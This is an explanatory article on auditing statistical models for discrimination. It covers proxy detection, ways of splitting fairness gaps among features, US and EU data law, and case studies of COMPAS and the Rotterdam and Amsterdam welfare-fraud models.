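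Two features can even reveal group membership completely when combined, though neither is related to it alone. Suppose half of the group's members and half of everyone else answer yes to each of two questions, but members always give the same answer to both and non-members always give different answers. Testing each feature separately would not detect any link to the group.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three, and each set can have many combinations of values. The more combinations an auditor checks, the more will look revealing by chance. Weerts and colleagues suggest algorithms that search for promising subgroups without trying them all, but the auditor still needs to check the results on new data.

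A model trained to predict the attribute from all the features can detect such combinations, but a high AUC doesn't show which features are responsible or whether the audited model uses them. This method can also miss rare values, so it complements tests of single features. Sharma leaves complex proxies to disparate-impact testing, which checks for unequal outcomes regardless of their source.

### Testing without knowing who is in the group

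Every test in this section requires data on group membership for at least a sample of people, which lenders often lack. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models. Many lenders estimate race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau paper had indicated was acceptable.

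The calculation starts with the odds based on the surname and updates them using the neighborhood. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to a group, and members are four times as likely as other people to live in a particular neighborhood. A person with that surname who lives there then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, of belonging to the group.

Estimating group membership makes proxies look weaker than they are. In an example from Sharma, the estimation method gives every true member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, and the group makes up half of the population. A region where 95% of people are members then appears to be only 86% members and misses the 95% threshold. Sharma solves this by lowering the threshold to 86%, using a sample with known membership to measure the method's errors.

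The correction works only if those errors don't depend on the feature under test. It therefore can't be used to test zip code, the best-known proxy for race in lending, because BISG uses address as an input to its estimate.

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, estimate a completely unrecorded attribute by finding clusters in the other features, then subtract each feature's association with those clusters. The method needs no labels, but unless race is known for some cases, an auditor cannot tell whether the clusters correspond to race or to something else, such as age or region.

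Even when a lender has estimates of race, its model developers often don't see them. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described a strict separation between the developers and a compliance team that runs the fairness tests. One engineer said developers could be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that found the problem. Another lender gives developers an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it, so they can't use repeated results to work out applicants' race.

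The compliance teams also check whether individual features have an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether they are highly correlated with a protected attribute. Some keep lists of green features, which have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow features, which need further analysis, and red features, which are banned. One engineer said that credit model testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

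These interviews describe a small sample, recruited partly through the researchers' professional networks. They took place before the 2026 changes to lending rules.

### What the law allows auditors to record

US rules on asking borrowers about race and sex depend on the type of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking, with exceptions such as voluntary self-tests. For mortgages, federal law requires many lenders to collect and report this information. A rule on small-business lending, which the CFPB revised in 2026, requires covered lenders to collect data about business owners. They have until January 1, 2028 to comply.

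The April 2026 changes to Regulation B concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs, according to the summary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The summary doesn't list the general ban on asking about race and sex. But the rule took away a reason to test, because from July 21 Regulation B no longer refers to disparate impact. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act itself as prohibiting disparate impact.

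Lenders may now do less disparate-impact testing. The interviewees said they did most of their fairness work because of regulators' examinations rather than private lawsuits, and one lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate could create additional legal risk. Reviews of individual features should be less affected, because they are meant to prevent disparate treatment, which remains illegal. But those reviews can miss proxies formed by a combination of features, which lenders would previously have found mainly through disparate-impact tests.

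The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. A provider may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient. The provider must restrict access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

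Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so an auditor doesn't need this exception to use them, although ordinary data protection rules still apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader exception that would also cover systems that are not high-risk and companies that use AI systems. A company that wants to hold data on ethnicity for an audit therefore has to check which version is in force.

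## Using contributions together with fairness metrics

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compute both the contribution of the protected attribute and the gap between the groups for the same model. Neither implies the other, and the salary models include an example of every combination. In the table, $x$ is years of experience, $z$ is past part-time work and $s$ is membership in the protected group. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The table uses marginal contributions, so a column that is not an input contributes zero.

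| Contribution of s | Group gap | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 1.75x + 2.19z, an unaware model fitted to have no gap | A bonus for part-time work offsets the group's shorter experience |
| Zero | −4.0 | 2.25x − 2.20z, the ordinary unaware model | A deduction for part-time work falls mostly on the group |
| ±1.0 | Zero | 2x + 2s, an aware model where career breaks cost no skill | A direct bonus offsets the group's shorter experience |
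| ±1.5 | −5.0 | 2x − 3s, the aware model | A direct penalty adds to the effect of shorter experience |

An auditor who checked only the contribution of $s$ would miss the second model's gap of 4,000 dollars, and one who checked only the gap would miss the third model's direct use of group membership. Both measures are zero for the first model, even though it adds 2,190 dollars for having worked part-time.

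Begley and colleagues retrained a model of the Adult income data with a penalty for using sex, until changing a person's sex no longer changed the prediction. The gap between men and women in average predicted probability fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 percentage points, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the people in the test data. They also corrected the original model to bring the gap close to zero. In the corrected model, sex contributed to the predictions, and together with relationship status it canceled the effects of marital status and the other features.

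A fairness metric can detect a disparity but can't show where in the model it arises. A feature's contribution identifies one pathway through the model, but an auditor still needs the metric to know whether outcomes differ. The auditor can connect the two by dividing the measured disparity among the features.

### Splitting a gap in average scores

In an additive model, every score is the intercept plus the contributions. The difference between two groups' average scores is therefore the sum of the differences between their average contributions:

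$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid s=1] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid s=0] = \sum_j \Big(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid s=1] - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid s=0]\Big)$$

The auditor averages each feature's contribution within each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The intercept and any choice of centering cancel in the subtraction. The auditor treats a term for a pair of features the same way, because it is one more term in the model's sum.

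In the salary data, members of the protected group average one year less experience and are 80 percentage points more likely to have worked part-time. That gives these shares of the gap, in thousands of dollars:

| Feature | Aware model, 2x − 3s | Unaware model, 2.25x − 2.20z |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 2 × (−1) = −2.00 | 2.25 × (−1) = −2.25 |
| Part-time work | 0 | −2.20 × 0.8 = −1.76 |
| Group membership | −3.00 | not an input |
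| Total | −5.00 | about −4.0 |

When the firm deleted the column, about 1,760 dollars of the 3,000-dollar penalty reappeared under part-time work and 250 under experience. The gap shrank by the other 990 dollars.

These shares can rank features differently from the global contribution scores. In the aware model, experience has a higher score than group membership (1.79 versus 1.5) but a smaller share of the gap. A certificate that both groups hold equally often could have the highest score and account for none of the gap.

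SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so the same subtraction works for models that are not additive. The auditor still has to say which version of SHAP they used, because different versions can give different shares. For the unaware model with experience as its only input, marginal SHAP values assign the whole gap of −2.6 to experience, while conditional values assign half of it to group membership.

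SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a 2020 tutorial by Lundberg, divides the disparity between men's and women's predicted default risk among a model's input features. It uses 10,000 simulated loan applicants, with men and women defaulting equally often. The model consists of boosted trees with one split each, so it is in effect a generalized additive model (GAM), and each feature's share of the disparity is in log-odds. When the simulation understated each woman's income by a random amount of up to 30,000 dollars, the model rated women as riskier, and the method correctly attributed the disparity to reported income.

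A harder test combined two errors. The simulation understated women's job history, which made them look riskier, and recorded 30% of women as defaulting instead of 40%, which made them look safer. The errors offset each other, so the average scores of men and women showed no measurable gap. The feature contributions still revealed both errors, because job history raised women's predicted risk and a purchase score correlated with sex lowered it.

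The tutorial then adds sex to the model's inputs. The purchase score's entire share moves to sex, while job history's share does not change. This separates the two errors, because the model had used the purchase score only as a proxy for sex, to reproduce the mistake in the recorded defaults. The two columns of the salary table allow the same comparison, but the separation is less clean there because experience also loses 250 dollars of its share when the firm adds group membership.

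### Why the split does not carry over to decisions

Many audits concern yes-or-no decisions, where the shares of the score gap no longer add up to the gap in the rate of favorable decisions. Suppose the firm invites employees to a management course if the aware model proposes a salary above the average proposal for people outside the protected group. If experience is normally distributed, the firm invites half of the people outside the group but only 0.6% of its members, a gap of 49.4 percentage points.

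If the firm removes the contribution of $s$, 15.9% of members qualify, which closes 15.2 points of the gap. If it keeps that contribution but credits every member with the missing year of experience, 6.7% qualify, which closes 6.1 points. Doing both closes all 49.4 points, far more than the two separate effects combined, because many members are so far below the cutoff that they need both corrections to qualify. Group membership therefore accounts for 15.2 points if the firm removes its contribution first, and 43.3 if it credits the experience first. A Shapley calculation averages the two to get 29.3. Averaging is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and other divisions are equally consistent with the data.

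The gap in decisions can also be large when the gap in average scores is zero. The following example builds on one in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023). A model outputs its only input, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. People with −1 or 1 form one group, and people with −2 or 2 form the other. Both groups have an average score of zero, and group membership has a SHAP value of zero for everybody, in both the marginal and conditional versions. With a cutoff of 1.5, the model would accept half of the second group and nobody in the first.

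Feature contributions to a score also don't directly explain gaps in error rates. Among people who would repay a loan, an auditor can divide the gap in average score between groups exactly into feature contributions, but equal opportunity compares the share of those people in each group who pass the cutoff.

### Splitting gaps in decisions and error rates

Begley and colleagues stay close to the additive identity by weighting each person's predicted probability so that the weighted average across everyone equals the gap between the groups. They then compute Shapley values of the weighted predictions. Because Shapley values scale with the output, each feature's share of the gap is the same as under Lundberg's subtraction, but in probabilities instead of log-odds. When they suppressed the model's use of sex, its share fell to zero and the shares of marital status and relationship status rose.

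A firm can't hide the total in this way, since the shares have to add up to the gap, but it can still move a share from one correlated feature to another that looks more respectable. The total is also a gap in predicted probabilities, which equals the gap in decisions only if the firm decides at random, accepting a person with a predicted probability of 70% seven times out of ten. A lender with a fixed cutoff instead accepts everyone above the cutoff and rejects everyone below it.

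*How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) presents a method that works on the decisions themselves. If a group's acceptance rate is $p$, the variance of its decisions is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $1-p$ gives $p$. The gap in acceptance rates between two groups is therefore a difference between two scaled variances. Established statistical methods can split a variance among features and combinations of features, and Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting shares fairness influence functions.

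They applied this to a logistic regression that predicts reoffending in the COMPAS data. The model predicted reoffending 17.4 percentage points more often for non-white defendants than for white defendants. The number of prior offenses accounted for 10 points of this gap, and the combination of sex and age narrowed it by 7.7. Without interaction terms, a logistic regression's score adds up each feature's effect separately, so joint effects like this one come from the cutoff that turns the score into a prediction. The estimated shares added up to only 14.5 of the 17.4 points, and 9.6 of those 14.5 were a remainder of many small shares.

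The method has a serious weakness for audits of a protected attribute. It splits the variance inside each group, where the attribute doesn't vary, so the attribute can't receive a share. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where a model accepts everybody in one group and nobody in the other, every feature gets zero. In the management course example, the method would assign all 49.4 points to experience, even though the model deducts 3,000 dollars for group membership.

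Ghosh and colleagues also report that sums of SHAP shares differ from the true gap in decisions by as much as 2.751, for a logistic regression on the Adult data. A difference between two acceptance rates cannot exceed 1, so the SHAP values were evidently in other units, probably log-odds. For decision trees, SHAP's median errors were between 0.000 and 0.041, at least as good as those of the new method on all four datasets. The comparison mostly shows the need to check that SHAP values and the decision gap are in the same units.

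In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) attributed a gap in error rates between men and women to a model's features. They trained the model on four features from the Adult data and measured the share of actual high earners it identified in each group. They then divided each share by 0.5, the rate for random guessing. The results for men and women differed by 0.482, which is about 24 percentage points in the original rates. The Shapley rule split this difference into 0.430 for age, 0.281 for weekly hours, 0.067 for education and −0.296 for marital status, so marital status narrowed the gap.

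Begley and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, where marital status was a major source of the disparity. The two studies used different metrics and feature sets, and either difference could explain the reversal. An auditor should not assume that a feature's share of the disparity under one metric holds under another.

The contributions also depend on the rule used to divide the total. Game theory offers other ways to do this, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried five. The amount assigned to age ranged from 0.131 to 0.817. Part of that range arises because one rule also halves the total, but even as a percentage of each rule's own total, age's share ranges from 54% to 170%. To deal with this disagreement, they count a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five rules find a significant difference. This makes the conclusion less dependent on one rule, but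 it isn't evidence that the majority divides the gap correctly.

### Removing a feature and measuring the gap again

An auditor can avoid dividing joint effects by removing one feature and measuring how the gap changes. The answer depends on whether the other weights stay as they are or the firm retrains the model. For the unaware salary model with a gap of about −4.0, the four possible results are, in thousands of dollars:

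| Feature removed | New gap, other weights unchanged | New gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | −1.76 | −3.2 |
| Part-time work | −2.25 | −2.6 |

Removing a feature and leaving the other weights unchanged reduces the gap by exactly that feature's share, so removing experience helps more than removing part-time work. After retraining, removing part-time work helps more, because the remaining feature takes over part of the effect of the one removed. A firm that plans to drop a feature and retrain needs the figures in the last column, since the shares only describe how the present model produces its gap.

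*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that rely on retraining. One leaves a feature out and the other shuffles its values, and each measures how a fairness metric changes when a new model is trained. The paper tests the scores on 1,000 simulated people with ten features. Five of the features affected the outcome, and two of those five were higher on average in the protected group. Both scores correctly singled out those two features as harmful to fairness.

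Retraining once per feature takes a lot of computation for tables with many columns, so Little and colleagues train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the columns. A feature's score compares the models trained without it to all the models. On the Adult data, "Husband" scored as the most harmful column, and weekly hours scored as harmful to fairness but useful for accuracy.

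They acknowledge that the shuffling score can miss a feature's effect when other features are correlated with it. The shortcut can instead overstate the effect. Each small model of the Adult data contains only about 19 of the 96 columns, so a model without "Husband" often lacks its best substitutes too, which the full model would have. A bad score for "Husband" therefore doesn't show that deleting it would close the gap. Besse and colleagues' models had no relationship column but still produced a large disparity between men and women.

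A removal experiment can also mislead if the fairness score is unreliable. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, studied 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State. Their score compares how prediction errors accumulate in two racial groups and equals 1 when the patterns are identical. Removing loan purpose and retraining raised the score in all four models, most in the random forest, from 0.67 to 0.75. They conclude that removing this feature considerably improves fairness, although the disparity remained statistically significant.

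Their own results give reason to doubt the improvement. The statistic behind their significance test, which corrects for unequal group sizes, moved in the opposite direction, rising in all four models and more than doubling in the random forest, from 19.4 to 40.9. In their simulation, where the minority was 10% of the people, deliberately making the minority's predictions less reliable raised a logistic regression's score from 0.59 to 0.72. The smaller racial group makes up 9% of the mortgage data, so a higher score there is weak evidence of better treatment.

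### Comparing whole distributions of contributions

Averages can hide differences in how a model treats two groups, as the example with −2, −1, 1 and 2 shows. Mougan and colleagues therefore compare the groups' entire distributions of SHAP values. They compute every person's SHAP values, leave out the one for the protected attribute, and train a second model to predict group membership from the rest. If the second model's AUC is reliably above 0.5, they conclude that the original model treats the groups unequally.

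The test can detect effects that cancel. The salary model $1.75x + 2.19z$ has no gap between groups, but its contributions predict group membership with an AUC of about 0.95. The test can also avoid flagging proxies that a model doesn't use. In a simulation with 10,000 people, one feature was correlated with the group but irrelevant to the outcome. The contributions gave an AUC of about 0.5, while a test on the raw features raised a false alarm.

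However, the AUC does not depend on the size of the contributions. It is about 0.76 for any model that bases pay only on experience, whether a year is worth 2,600 dollars, 2,000 dollars or one dollar, because the contributions carry the same information as experience itself. The aware model $2x - 3s$ also has an AUC of 0.76, because the test leaves out the 3,000-dollar penalty.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that an AUC better than chance proves that a model treats groups differently. That claim seems too strong. A model that sets every salary at 2,000 dollars per year of experience fails the test whenever one group has less experience, even though any two people with equal experience get the same salary. The test is better suited to finding models that need a closer look, with the gap in dollars or acceptance rates reported next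 to the AUC.

### When a feature with a large share may be legitimate

All of these methods are open to the objection that a feature may account for most of a gap and still belong in the model. Experience accounts for 2,000 dollars of the gap in the aware salary model, and the firm may have good reasons to pay for experience. The experience column may also understate what members of the group can do.

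Splitting a fairness metric into feature contributions doesn't show whether a feature's share comes from errors in the data or a real difference between groups. The SHAP tutorial uses the example of reported income, whose share would look the same whether women's incomes were understated or really lower. If they were understated, correcting the records makes the model both more accurate and more equal. If they were really lower, the firm has to decide how to handle a real difference in risk. Finding out which is true requires checking the records against another source, such as payroll data for a random sample from each group.

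Adding the protected attribute to the inputs, as in the salary table, removes the part of a feature's contribution that came only from its role as a proxy for group membership. The 2,000 dollars still attributed to experience need to be justified on their merits.

Another common approach is to declare some features legitimate and compare only people who are equal on them. Begley and colleagues' method allows for this, and Ferrara describes a test of whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for the relevant features. This prevents an auditor from counting ordinary differences in qualifications as discrimination, but it assumes that the model weights the legitimate features properly. The unaware model $2.6x$ would pass because it has no gap among people with equal experience, even though 600 of the 2,600 dollars per year of experience come from the penalty.

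A large share is best treated as a reason to ask the firm to defend the feature as job related, and to look for a less harmful alternative to it. The alternative also has to be chosen carefully. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that if a feature raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off.

### An order for the audit

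The cheap steps come first in the following order, and each result determines how much the auditor may conclude.

1. Fix the decision, the groups and the sample, and calculate how small a gap the sample can detect. With 100 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, a 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way. If a smaller gap would matter, the auditor needs more data before drawing any conclusion. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule often flag noise in small groups.
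2. Measure the gap in actual decisions and the gap in average scores, with intervals. A clear gap justifies a search for its source and may support a claim of disparate impact, but it doesn't identify a cause. A narrow interval around zero justifies saying that outcomes are similar by that metric, while a wide one justifies nothing.
3. Change only the protected attribute in each record and see whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses the attribute directly, which justifies a legal review for disparate treatment whatever the gap. If none does, the auditor can rule out direct use but not proxies.
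4. Split the score gap among the features, keeping the signs, even if the total is close to zero. Large shares with opposite signs justify reporting that the model treats some people in each group differently from others. Repeat the split within important segments. Atif and Giudici cite a study of mortgage data in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a strong one among applications for large loans.
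5. Train an aware model on the same records and compare the shares. A share that moves to the protected attribute justifies calling the feature a proxy, to that extent. If the two are so closely correlated that the shares change from one training run to the next, the auditor should report the range and not choose a figure.
6. Check the measurement and relevance of the features whose shares remain. Bad records justify a correction, and an irrelevant feature should go. A relevant, well-measured feature justifies keeping part of the gap, if no alternative predicts as well with a smaller one.
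7. Make the change on a copy of the model, whether by masking, retraining or correcting a column, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on people who played no part in choosing it. A smaller gap there justifies putting that version into use, and the audit has to start again when the firm retrains the model or moves the cutoff.

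## Audits of systems in use

The seven-step audit requires the model, its inputs, each person's group and a record of what happened to people afterwards. Outsiders who examine a working system rarely get all four. The auditors of the five systems below each had a different part of this evidence, which largely determined what they could prove.

### COMPAS and the dispute over race

COMPAS gives a defendant one score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of violent crime. Its owner, equivant (formerly Northpointe), collects up to 137 questionnaire items per person. The published formula for the violence score adds five terms: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a term for work and education. Race is not one of the terms, and the weights are secret. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant stated that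 most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk scores.

Tan and colleagues could not run the score on new cases, so they used ProPublica's file of scores, personal features and later arrests in Broward County, Florida. They compared a model trained to mimic the score with a model trained to predict reoffending. Relative to the recorded outcomes, the score overstated risk for African American defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men. For 18- and 19-year-olds, risk was low in the mimic model but higher than at any other age in the outcome model, though only 3% of the people in the file were between 18 and 20. The effect of the number of prior offenses was similar in both models, which makes it less likely that the other differences are errors in the mimic model.

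Tan and colleagues' own test showed that the file probably lacks something the score uses, which weakens their result for race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, listed what outsiders can reconstruct. They had all 4 items on criminal involvement and 8 of the 9 on history of violence, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. If answers to those missing questions differ between racial groups, a mimic model will use race as a substitute for them, just as the model in the salary example used group membership as a substitute for part-time work.

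Tan and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar records, by more than the recorded outcomes justified. The result does not show that the formula includes race.

Rudin and colleagues tried to get around the missing items by looking at the lowest scores:

1. Select people with no criminal history whose current arrest is their first. If every term except the two for age can only add risk, the lowest score at each age should consist of the age terms alone.
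2. Fit a curve to these lowest scores.
3. Subtract the curve from everyone's score.
4. Predict what remains from age and criminal history, once with race and once without.

On the raw scale behind the 1-to-10 score for general crime, the curve falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The published formula implies a straight line, and ProPublica's regression, which had found a large effect of race, used three broad age bands. Because the Black defendants were younger, a regression that describes the effect of age badly can attribute part of it to race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reported in a preprint of the paper that the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

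Adding race in step 4 hardly improved the predictions. The typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted trees. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

However, scores can differ substantially by race even if they depend on it only "weakly". If Black defendants score $d$ points higher than everyone else with the same other features, adding race lowers the average squared error by at most $d^2/4$. The linear model's squared error fell by about 0.0125, so if one such difference caused the whole improvement, $d$ is at least 0.22 points, which for a defendant under 33 is equivalent to being four years younger. This difference might come from race, from the missing questions about work and drugs, or from errors in the data, and nobody can tell which without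 the questionnaire answers.

The method also depends on assumptions that only the company can check, and it uses data from only about 100 people for each age curve. Northpointe replied that its published formula was an informal description. It also objected that the score counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer link between the score and criminal history. This casts some doubt on their earlier finding that the score depends only weakly on criminal history.

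The two audits are compatible, because a score that ignores race but uses answers about jobs and schooling could produce both sets of results. Rudin and colleagues' criticism about missing features applies to Tan and colleagues' audit, but their criticism of ProPublica's age bands does not, because Tan and colleagues' GAMs fit a flexible curve for age in both models.

Age alone can also produce racial gaps in error rates like those COMPAS is known for. The preprint tested a rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its false-positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false-negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, so age probably doesn't fully explain them.

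Errors in these outcomes affect any audit that uses them as a benchmark. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets of this type can contain numerous measurement biases and errors, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing mistake in the two-year recidivism files. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overstates their risk. The score would then overstate their actual risk by more than Tan and colleagues measured.

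### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their predicted risk of breaking the rules. The city referred the top 10% for investigation, and investigators called in roughly 1,000 people a year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so it had no shape functions to plot.

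The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports gained more access to this model than any outsider has had to COMPAS. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how its reporters sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. The city handed over the model itself when faced with possible court action. It refused to release the training data, but sent charts of each variable in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the actual records. The records did not include names or show who had broken the rules.

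With the model file, the reporters could change an input and see how the score changed. Some columns had to change together, since a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child, and Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such rules. To test gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data, one with everyone set to male and one with everyone set to female, and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies comes from the gender column alone. They also compared the scores of actual men and women, whose other features differ as well. The table shows how the two comparisons differ.

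| Characteristic | Comparing actual recipients | Changing the input for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's average score is 0.01 higher | Women's average score is almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents are 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data | 1.09 times, for parents of one child |
| Dutch language requirement | The model flags people who have not passed almost twice as often | More than 1.5 times as often |

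Women's other features offset about half of the direct effect of gender, so comparing actual men and women understates how much the model uses the gender column. For parenthood, most of the disparity comes from other features, such as past relationships.

When only gender changed, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men, although the average difference in score was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small difference affected who was flagged because the city investigated only the people at the top of the ranking, and many scores lay close together near the cutoff.

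About 20 columns recorded some aspect of language, and the reporters tested the ones on Dutch proficiency together. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when they set these columns to poor for everybody as when they set them to good for everybody. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk based on language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

Age affected scores more than gender or parenthood, the other two characteristics the reporters compared. Changing it moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest people scoring highest. Only 52 people in the training data (0.4%) were under 27, although this group makes up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. The model's scores in thousands of decisions about young people were therefore based on very few cases.

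The reporters lacked data on outcomes, so they could not establish whether the flagged groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more errors about them. Copying the whole dataset with one value changed also creates records of unlikely people, such as a 65-year-old with a small child. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results, but synthetic records altered in the same way have the same problem. The training data were also unrepresentative because about half of the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city counted honest mistakes as well as fraud as rule-breaking.

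Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had stopped using the model in 2021, after changing the selection of variables four times without removing the bias its own tests had found. It also concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, predicted which new welfare applications deserved an investigation, a judgment caseworkers used to make. It was an EBM with 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and ethnic background, as well as postal codes, which were a likely proxy. They dropped age after objections from a council of welfare recipients and advocates, which opposed the whole project.

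According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The city gave reporters its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

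The city's main fairness metric was the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group. It chose this to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives this and three other metrics for the first version of the model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
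|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three metrics are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that investigators found about 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Such different base rates make it hard to satisfy several metrics at once. But the base rates may be biased, since the city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

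To correct the first version, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for the remaining applications. This weakens the link between nationality and the target, so the trained model relies less on features that predict the target mainly through nationality. The developers needed applicants' nationalities to train the model but not to run it.

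The city tested both versions on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without affecting the applicants, and then used the reweighted one in a live pilot. It had also measured the caseworkers' own errors.

| Who screened the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First version, past applications | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
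| Reweighted version, past applications | Almost no difference by nationality, but men still more often than women |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

Reweighting worked as intended on past applications, but it also widened the gap in the last metric of the earlier table and a disparity affecting full-time parents. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

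In the pilot, the disparities reversed. Chance may explain part of this, because the model processed only about 1,600 applications. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. A relative difference of 22% between the sexes would then be about 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 points either way, so chance alone could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, the difference would be about 6 points, with an interval of 4.5 points either way, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large.

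The applicants or the investigators' judgments may also have changed. An EBM makes this fairly easy to investigate because its formula stayed the same between the two tests. The auditor can average each feature's contribution within each group, once for the earlier applications and once for the pilot. If the average for some feature rose among Dutch applicants, the applicants had changed. If none of the averages changed, the model was probably flagging each group about as often as before, and the investigators had become more likely to clear the women and Dutch nationals it flagged. A change in the investigators' judgments is worth checking for because caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and an investigator's verdict decides whether a flag counts as wrong.

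The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations and find more of the applications with real problems, but during the pilot, investigations increased and the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to a cutoff that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how many applications had problems.

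The City of Amsterdam gives a more favorable public account in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch algorithm register. It states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than an employee does. These claims match the results of tests on past applications but not those of the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. It dates the pilot to April–July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August.

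In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later told the council that continuing would have been "very difficult to justify" with a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, said the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating, but he had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

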